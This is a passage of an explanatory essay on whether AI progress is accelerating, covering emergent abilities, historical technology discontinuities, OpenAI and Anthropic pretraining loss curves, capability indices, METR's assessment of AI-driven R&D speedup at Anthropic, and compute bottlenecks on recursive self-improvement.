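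Each column has its own period of rapid gains, which comes later for longer tasks, and no row stands out. The length of task that the system finishes half the time doubles whenever the error rate halves, so a chart of that length would show steady exponential growth. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a chart of this kind, measuring a task's length by how long people take to do it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length that leading models could manage doubled every four months in the original version of the chart.

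*Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, also divides a long task into necessary steps, but uses the chance of doing each step well enough given that the earlier ones went well. In real tasks, that chance may change along the way, since an early mistake can make later work harder. A system may also catch its own mistakes. Learning to notice and repair half of them would have the same effect as halving the error rate, and if the system learned this all at once, the jump in reliability would be real. Researchers would need to score each step, not just the whole task, to distinguish such a jump from gradual improvement.

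### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 and 2023, researchers argued over whether capabilities jump or only appear to. Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of their examples, GPT-3's scores on adding three-digit numbers stayed close to zero as the models grew, then rose sharply at about 13 billion weights.

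Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly right answer. When they scored the arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. With larger sets of questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. They also made apparently emergent abilities appear in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

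Their result explains many of the sharp curves, but it doesn't make strict scoring wrong. An accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit, and a program that almost compiles doesn't run. People may therefore start using a system for a job quite suddenly even though its underlying skill rose gradually, which matters for the economic side of takeoff. The smoother measures give warning of this if someone knows which one to watch and what level it has to reach.

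### Thresholds

Some smooth changes do have abrupt effects that no scoring rule would remove. The usual example is nuclear fission. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* applies this example to AI on the website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Each neutron in a lump of uranium produces some average number of new ones. If that average is 0.99, a thousand neutrons dwindle to fewer than one after 1,000 generations, but if it is 1.01, they grow to about 21 million. Adding a little more uranium raises the average smoothly from one value to the other, without changing how any single neutron behaves.

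The essay cites Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzees and humans as evidence that intelligence has such thresholds, and adds that human brains grew gradually to three or four times the size of chimpanzees' brains. AI might cross a similar threshold when a model gets somewhat larger, when developers fix its weak long-term memory, or when AI can build better AI. The memory fix is especially interesting on the history-based account, because it would mean that how the system learned had held it back, rather than its size.

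The essay also concedes that nobody knows where the thresholds are. The changes that mattered for early humans may not matter for AI, since language models had language and a good deal of science from the start. There has already been a fair test of size alone. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4, released four years later, about 1.8 trillion. That is like repeating the increase in size from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's between five and six times. The models improved enormously, but they still couldn't do most human work.

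Crossing a threshold need not lead to fast growth, either. A chain reaction explodes because its generations are so short. If each took a thousandth of a second, a multiplication factor of 1.01 would double the number of neutrons in about 0.07 seconds. If each generation were a three-month training run, the same factor would take 17 years to produce one doubling. For the same reason, growth in the research equation starts slowly when r is only slightly above 1.

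Physicists could also tell that the threshold was approaching. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago counted neutrons as they added each layer to the first nuclear pile, and used the counts to predict which layer would make it critical. They knew from theory what to measure. To do the same, AI researchers would need a reliable measurement of r, which nobody has. The fission example shows that smooth inputs can produce explosive outputs, but it gives no reason to think AI is close to such a point.

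### How often technologies have jumped

In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), Katja Grace of AI Impacts collected arguments for expecting a sudden advance near AGI. She didn't yet find any of them that compelling, but suspected she was missing something because many thoughtful people disagreed. She and her colleagues also searched the history of technology for discontinuities. Such precedents can at least indicate how common large jumps are.

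By 2020 researchers had examined 37 trends, such as the height of buildings, the speed of travel across the Atlantic and the highest temperature at which a material superconducts. For each trend, they fitted a line or an exponential curve to the earlier records, then calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each new record was worth. Their method therefore measures jumps in level. Ten events clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once, and five more delivered between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events departed from the fitted trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too sparse or erratic to be sure that anything remarkable had happened.

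Some of the ten exploited a new physical principle, as the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons did. Others came from building a familiar thing much bigger. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, raised the record for ship length so far that nobody built a longer ship until 1899. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 nearly doubled the record for the span of a suspension bridge. A company that spent far more than its rivals on one training run could produce a jump of this second kind without any new idea.

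Whether a jump appears also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons raised explosive power per kilogram by as much as thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate would have. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, although its evidence on cost was weak.

With ten large jumps in 37 trends, at most about a quarter of the trends contained one. If the trends covered a century each on average, the base rate for a large jump in any one trend was about 1 in 370 a year. Some of the records went back much further, which would make jumps rarer still. AI Impacts chose many of the trends because someone had suggested that they contained a discontinuity, so a random sample would probably have contained fewer jumps.

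A large jump can be unlikely in any one trend but fairly likely in at least one of many. If 20 AI benchmarks moved independently, each with a 1 in 370 chance of a large jump per year, the chance of at least one such jump within a decade would be about 42 per cent. A sudden advance on a single test would therefore not be surprising, but a sudden advance in most abilities at once would be much rarer.

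The survey's scale is also too coarse for a field that improves as quickly as AI. If the length of task a model can finish doubles every four months, it doubles 30 times in ten years, which is about a billionfold increase. A jump worth one year of progress would increase it eightfold and could change which jobs AI can do. The survey was designed to find much larger jumps, so it provides almost no evidence about how often jumps of this size occur.

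### OpenAI's loss curve

The best recent candidate for a sharp change is in pretraining, where the measure is precise and gives partial credit. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures, partly to propose shared limits on the pace of development. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that today's AI methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a vast body of data. If so, better prediction is the most important kind of progress.

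The figures cover 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, and OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out sample of its own code. Two days later, METR researchers fitted two straight line segments to the data, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

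The numbers look small because they are logarithms. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.904, so it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, scored 0.761, or about 47 per cent. These gains multiply with each token, just as reliability multiplies with each step of a task. For a typical 20-token line of code, the newer model gives the correct line about 17 times the probability that the older one did.

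If effective compute grows by a constant factor every year, the power law that links error to compute would predict a slowdown rather than a speedup, because each year's growth removes less error than the last. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, effective compute would have to grow by about seven times as many factors of ten each year.

How extraordinary a sevenfold steepening would be depends on how fast OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining was growing before. If it was growing tenfold a year, it would have had to grow about 180,000-fold in the nine months from February to November 2026. Ordinary research and spending don't produce such an increase. If it was only doubling each year, the same steepening would require a 38-fold increase over those months, which a company could achieve by training on about six times as much compute with methods about six times as efficient.

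### A backlog arriving at once

OpenAI's starting rate may have been low. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025 with a loss of 0.876. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5 scored about the same a year or so later. So the flat part of the curve partly reflects OpenAI's decision to release models with weaker pretraining than it already knew how to achieve.

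In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation based on this history. gw says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this reading, OpenAI first fixed its problems with pretraining, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used computing power that had been accumulating, perhaps in several overlapping training runs. Outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left enough time.

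gw does not insist that this is true but calls it the hypothesis to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. That seems fair. The explanation uses only events that people already knew about, and it accounts for the date of the bend. The main alternative is that AI has begun to speed up the research itself. Pachocki does expect AI to contribute to a burst of better training algorithms, but he expects it as early as 2027, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, so even he doesn't need it to explain the 2026 figures.

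If gw is right, the apparent change in slope is a jump in level spread over several months. METR's fit can't distinguish the two, because it joins two straight segments at the bend and so treats any improvement after February as a new slope. On METR's figures, loss fell by about 0.19 over the four years to November 2026, or 0.047 a year on average. A company that had improved its pretraining steadily at that rate would have reached the same loss without a bend. A longer record could distinguish a change in slope from a jump. From GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, a lasting change in slope would take loss to about 0.605 by November 2027, while a return to the four-year average would take it only to about 0.714.

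The unreleased model that OpenAI had in November 2026 scored 0.732, 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra. That gap equals just over two months of progress at the new rate, or about 16 months at the old one. The improvement hadn't stopped by then, though a large backlog might take more than nine months to work through.

Part of the bend could also come from the measurement. Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. The sample is also entirely code, so a model trained on a larger share of code would score better without predicting other text any better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains.

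OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new one has a larger vocabulary and usually needs fewer tokens for the same text. This raises the average loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well, because the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, loss fell faster before 2026 than the figures show, and the ratio of seven is too high. The fall during 2026 would still be real unless the tokenizer changed again.

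### Anthropic's loss curve

If AI had sped up pretraining research across the industry, other companies' curves should bend as well. On 4 December, Anthropic published its own curve, going back to the first Claude model, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 listed the figures by model in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025. It had reached 0.250 by April 2026, and an internal model scored 0.225 that November.

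From March 2023 to April 2026, loss therefore fell by about 0.020 a year. From then until November it fell roughly twice as fast, by about 0.043 a year, but that figure relies on an unreleased model. Among released models, the lowest loss after April was Fable 5.2's 0.237. That model came at least five months after April's, so the rate was at most 0.031 a year, or about one and a half times the earlier rate.

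METR also thinks that Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article. It suggests that the two curves differ partly because OpenAI's was nearly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The difference would be expected if much of OpenAI's faster fall was a recovery from its own delays. It is weaker evidence against AI having sped up research, since a modest speedup at both companies would also fit.

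A loss of 0.225 against 0.732 does not mean that Anthropic's models predict text three times as well, because the companies used different texts, and some texts are easier to predict than others. Their tokenizers may also divide the same text differently, which changes the loss per token. If two models predict a line of code equally well, each with a total loss of 12, but one company's tokenizer splits the line into 20 tokens and the other's into 15, the reported losses are 0.6 and 0.8.

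Percentages don't solve the problem, because every text contains some uncertainty that no model could remove. Anthropic's loss fell by 28 per cent between Claude 1 and the November model. That is 78 per cent of the removable loss if a perfect predictor would score 0.2 on Anthropic's text, but only 41 per cent if it would score 0.1. Neither company knows this minimum loss exactly, so it is safer to compare each with its own past.

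### Why the capability indices did not bend

Neither Epoch AI's capabilities index (the ECI) nor METR's (the MCI) shows progress accelerating in early 2026, although a sevenfold speedup in pretraining should make models improve faster at actual work.

The arbitrary units of an index don't explain this. If capability depended only on loss, through some smooth curve, the index would rise at a rate equal to the slope of that curve multiplied by the rate at which loss falls. The slope is the same just before and just after the bend, so the index would speed up there by the same factor of seven, whatever its units. Noise could hide a small change but is unlikely to hide one that large, so something besides loss must be moving the index.

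Kaplan points to reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns to do more of whatever scored well. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The table pairs some of the loss figures with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
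| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The index scores aren't strictly comparable between companies either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in their public one. But even within each company, changes in score didn't match changes in loss. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points over Fable 5 while loss fell by only 0.002. Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 points while loss fell by 0.011, more than five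 times as much.

On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested a more specific explanation, which Techkoll describes. Models differ in how well they predict each token and in how well they use a long series of tokens, such as a chain of reasoning. Progress in the second skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. The ECI and the MCI both let models write as much as is useful, so they reward both skills. The balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models over time.

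Suppose an index rises 16 points a year. In each of the first two years, better use of long reasoning adds 14 points and better prediction adds 2. In the third year, prediction adds 14 and long reasoning adds 2. Prediction's contribution has grown sevenfold, but the index still rises by 16 points.

OpenAI's scores on the AECI are consistent with this. The score rose at about 24 points a year in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, while loss stayed flat. It rose more slowly, at about 17 points a year, in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, even though loss fell by 0.141. METR's researchers offer the idea only as a possibility, in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports. The idea also doesn't explain why one kind of progress would have slowed just as the other sped up. One plausible reason is that a company has limited compute and researchers, and moves them to whichever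 kind of training it expects to gain more from.

Growth in the indices had already sped up once, when reasoning models arrived in 2024. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. It repeatedly fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, adding one data point each time. On three of the measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the data don't establish a sharp break.

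The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This result fits METR's suggestion, because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, which gives them less opportunity to benefit from extended work. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before the reasoning models, which is too little to rule out an acceleration. The three measures that did show acceleration concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

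An index of the best model available at each date can also start rising faster without the whole industry speeding up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, separates the ECI by company and finds that only OpenAI accelerated in 2024. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled, it overtook the other companies, and from then on its trend was the industry's trend. Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025, for reasons that are still disputed.

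METR's chart of task lengths is better evidence of the rate of progress than of the level of capability at a given date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is nearly five months of progress at one doubling every four months. If the estimates were wrong by the same factor for every task, the whole line would shift and no false jump would appear. But people failed some of the tasks, and METR had to estimate those times by other means. If its estimates for the hardest tasks were too high, the first models to master them would seem to jump ahead.

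METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Progress on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential, but the models did worse at judgement, according to Newsroom America. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the new AI tests that the models designed at METR's request useful.

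A count of useful designs gives no credit for partly correct ones, like the strict scoring that made arithmetic look emergent. A model that doesn't know how to design a test would score zero, and so would a model that always gets nine parts out of ten right and the last one wrong. METR's staff could tell these cases apart by grading each part of a design separately and repeating the exercise with every new model.

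## Whether AI research can keep accelerating without more compute

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress would keep speeding up even if developers added no more compute. Benchmark scores alone can't show whether this is happening, because hiring, new training methods and extra compute can also speed up progress. The most detailed evidence so far comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic from the inside.

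### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees between 12 August and 29 October, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's own use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

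METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. The estimate relies on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores on the index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

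That interval depends on METR's preferred way of analysing the scores. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later gains look larger than they were. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case including the rivals could distort the comparison.

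METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, this would mean that it would have improved them about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers described "signs of life".

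Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, so the public has the index calculation but not the grounds for the 80 per cent. Publishing everything might not settle the matter. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

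With so much missing, METR's independence matters. The nonprofit depends on donations, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), but it needs companies to give it access, and it admits that it could lose access if it criticises redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. However, Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

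The result also bears on Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automated research must be a plausible cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has; she works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The estimate is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be on either side of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

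### A late start, a jump or a feedback loop

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that the research may have sped up without help from AI. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may have caused both OpenAI's speedup in 2024 and Anthropic's about a year later, when Anthropic adopted it too. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of the time weren't good enough.

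If AI assistance had produced a separate acceleration, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up a second time, since its researchers use coding agents too. nostalgebraist points out that each company's pace has doubled only once, so the industry isn't moving at four times its original pace. The AECI scores are consistent with this, since OpenAI's models gained points more slowly between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra than between GPT-4o and o3.

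The explanation has a timing problem, though. Anthropic released a model that could reason at length in February 2025, about eight months before the break that METR measured. For the explanation to hold, Anthropic would have had to adopt reinforcement learning well before using it on a large scale. That is possible, because the change had several parts. According to Epoch AI, developers began using more compute to run models, doing more reinforcement learning, and training models to write out their reasoning, all within the same few months. METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025 is also consistent with a late start. METR disagrees with Anthropic about what has kept the pace high since then, and Anthropic redacted its reasons.

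In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) proposes a jump followed by faster growth. dprkay redrew METR's chart and fitted the jump at Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a family larger than Anthropic's Opus models. After the jump, scores rose at 1.63 times their earlier rate, or 1.69 times when dprkay allowed ten weeks for the new model to affect research. dprkay expected a jump because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7.

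With only one year of data, these patterns are barely distinguishable. Suppose the index had been rising 15 points a year. If it then jumped 5 points and grew at 24 points a year, it would gain 29 points in the first year, the same as if it had grown steadily at 29 points a year. After two more years, the steady path would be 10 points ahead.

A jump with no change of slope fits the data less well. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step at Mythos with progress otherwise unchanged, but argues that scores from its unreleased models rule this out. Including those scores raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay accepts that there was more than a jump, but points out that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. They are probably different versions of the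 same pretrained models, in which case they provide less independent evidence than two new models would.

dprkay's best guess is that the pace has reached about twice the old rate only recently, and was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026. A rate that keeps rising is what a feedback loop should produce, whereas a late start on reinforcement learning would give one doubling and then a straight line. But dprkay warns that the pattern could be noise. Anthropic's own staff don't all favour the feedback loop either. Of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report, two named hiring as one of the biggest factors, and another preferred an explanation that didn't involve AI, which Anthropic redacted.

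### From ability to labour to effort

Even if AI caused most of the speedup, it might not cause another. Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages in *Updates from METR report*. More capable AI supplies more research labour. That labour adds to total research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments. That effort produces more capable AI. The loop accelerates only if the combined effect of these stages outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

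Suppose a ten-point gain on a capabilities index makes the remaining ideas so hard to find that research effort must double to keep progress at its old pace. If the gain triples research labour while experiments stay fixed, and the two matter equally, effort rises by a factor of the square root of 3, or about 1.7, so progress slows even though labour has tripled. If the gain multiplies labour by five, effort rises by a factor of about 2.2 and progress speeds up.

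Davidson thinks the evidence is strongest for the stage from ability to labour. Anthropic's index rose by only about two years' worth of earlier progress, much less than he would have expected AI to need before it could supply so much labour. But estimates of that labour vary widely. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argued that if each line were as good and as concise as before, standard economic models would still imply that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

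Part of the difficulty is deciding what a productivity multiple means. In April, Anthropic suggested that Mythos Preview made its employees about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a claim that AI help was worth as much as giving every employee four hours to work with for every actual hour, for meetings and thinking as well as coding. It judges a gain that large very unlikely.

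By November, Cotra was arguing for a figure closer to tenfold, working backwards from the doubling of progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, and better algorithms used to provide half of the growth in effective compute, algorithmic progress must become three times as fast for the total to double. If algorithms provided two-thirds, it must become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allowed for a speedup of two to three times. She then assumed that labour and experiment compute matter about equally for finding better algorithms, so labour must rise by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times.

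Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep the new pace. Taking this into account, Cotra roughly estimated a tenfold speedup, close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally report. But her calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't be evidence that AI did, and informal self-reports are weak support for such an important number.

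Davidson sees a smaller change in how research effort turns into AI ability. If part of the speedup came from something other than AI, each unit of effort may have produced more progress than before. So the more sceptics doubt that AI supplied the extra labour, the more they should suspect that progress has become easier, unless hiring or the growth of experiment compute also sped up. Extra labour from AI and easier progress would each strengthen the feedback loop. However, the argument depends on the faster pace being real, and a run of easy gains from scaling up reinforcement learning could end before AI takes over the research.

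People can therefore draw different forecasts from the same report. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus on whether progress will accelerate or plateau. It warns that new data may not resolve the disagreement because each side starts from different assumptions about how AI research works.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the strength of the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. They calculated it by multiplying the elasticities along the loop, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. In their rough calculation, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimated that the actual gain since the launch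 of coding agents had been about 9 per cent per point. Over ten points, a 9 per cent gain compounds to 2.4-fold and a 15 per cent gain to fourfold.

That suggests the loop was well short of self-sustaining. But the paper came out in September, before METR's assessment, and its estimate is an average based on engineers' reports of how much AI helped them. Cunningham and colleagues found ample evidence that the return was rising, so a self-sustaining acceleration could still begin soon.

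### Waiting for experiments

Davidson changed his view least on whether extra labour can raise total effort when compute doesn't grow faster. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and an untested idea isn't much use. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs. Most of the rest went on experiments. If AI produces ten times as many ideas but the chips can test no more than before, most of the ideas will have to wait to be tested.

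A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a share w of each research cycle consists of waiting for experiments, and extra labour shortens only the rest. If labour becomes L times as productive, then

speed of progress = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/L)

Even infinitely fast researchers would make progress only 1.25 times as fast if four-fifths of the cycle is waiting, and at most five times as fast if one-fifth is. The table compares these cases with Cotra's assumption that speed rises with the square root of labour and has no fixed ceiling.

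| Research labour multiplied by | Four-fifths waiting | One-fifth waiting | Square root of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 10 |

If AI has made algorithmic progress two to three times as fast, as Cotra infers, waiting can't take up four-fifths of the cycle, because then no amount of labour could produce that speedup. For the same reason, Davidson counts the doubling of Anthropic's pace as evidence against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, on which labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. He finds it more plausible that compute caps progress at several times today's pace. The doubling doesn't test that view, because with ten times the labour, a fivefold cap and no cap give nearly the same speed. The difference becomes clear only at much higher levels of automation.

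No one held Anthropic's compute fixed, either. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. A company that gets more chips every year can keep running larger experiments. If that growth stopped, the same AI researchers might achieve much less.

Some algorithms also help only at large scale. By one estimate in the same paper, pretraining methods improve efficiency about 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold in the largest, which compounds over five years to about 8-fold and 98-fold. If training runs stopped growing, researchers might never discover the methods that would have worked in larger ones, and Davidson warns that progress could then be much slower.

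METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months, a finding that *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) considers important. This is weak evidence against an early stall, but METR wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. A year is also too short to show whether research would hit a ceiling at several times the current pace.

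Acceleration could also begin and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two procedures each take half the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that procedure ten times as efficient cuts the total compute to 55 per cent of the original. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Some of the easily checked gains also have low ceilings. If a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical efficiency, its efficiency can at most double.

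In practice, companies that improve their AI can usually buy more chips. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold per year in early 2026. Revenue pays for compute, so progress could keep accelerating even if better software alone couldn't sustain the acceleration.

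### Doing more tasks and doing them cheaply

The growth equation with the ratio r treats all software progress as one quantity. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this makes quantity a perfect substitute for quality. If that were true, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

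Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, instead divides AI research into many tasks that depend on one another. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much useful work developers get from each unit of compute used to run AI. Doing an automated task better counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli treats a system that does a task very well like one that does it adequately with less compute. The model holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed.

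Efficiency alone can't sustain an explosion. Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of the work almost for free, and the other 10 per cent still needs people. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, researchers can move all their time to that 10 per cent, but research becomes at most ten times as fast, however cheap the automated tasks become. If more work on some tasks can partly make up for less on others, the limit rises to about 370 times the original speed under Tadepalli's central assumption about this substitution.

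Greater AI capability can't keep research accelerating on its own either. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. If AI learns to do every task without becoming more efficient, the company still has the equivalent of only 2,000 researchers, with its AI labour spread over more tasks. Efficiency gains let the same chips do the work of more researchers. Without those gains, progress eventually slows because new ideas become harder to find.

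An explosion therefore needs both margins to have returns above 1. Tadepalli's return on efficiency is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, which is the ratio r applied to running AI rather than training it. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale these are growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, so

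return on efficiency = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

This is only just enough. The 0.92 figure is based on four sources for the growth in efficiency. The one Tadepalli considers most relevant tracks the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, but it covers only a small set of open models over a short period.

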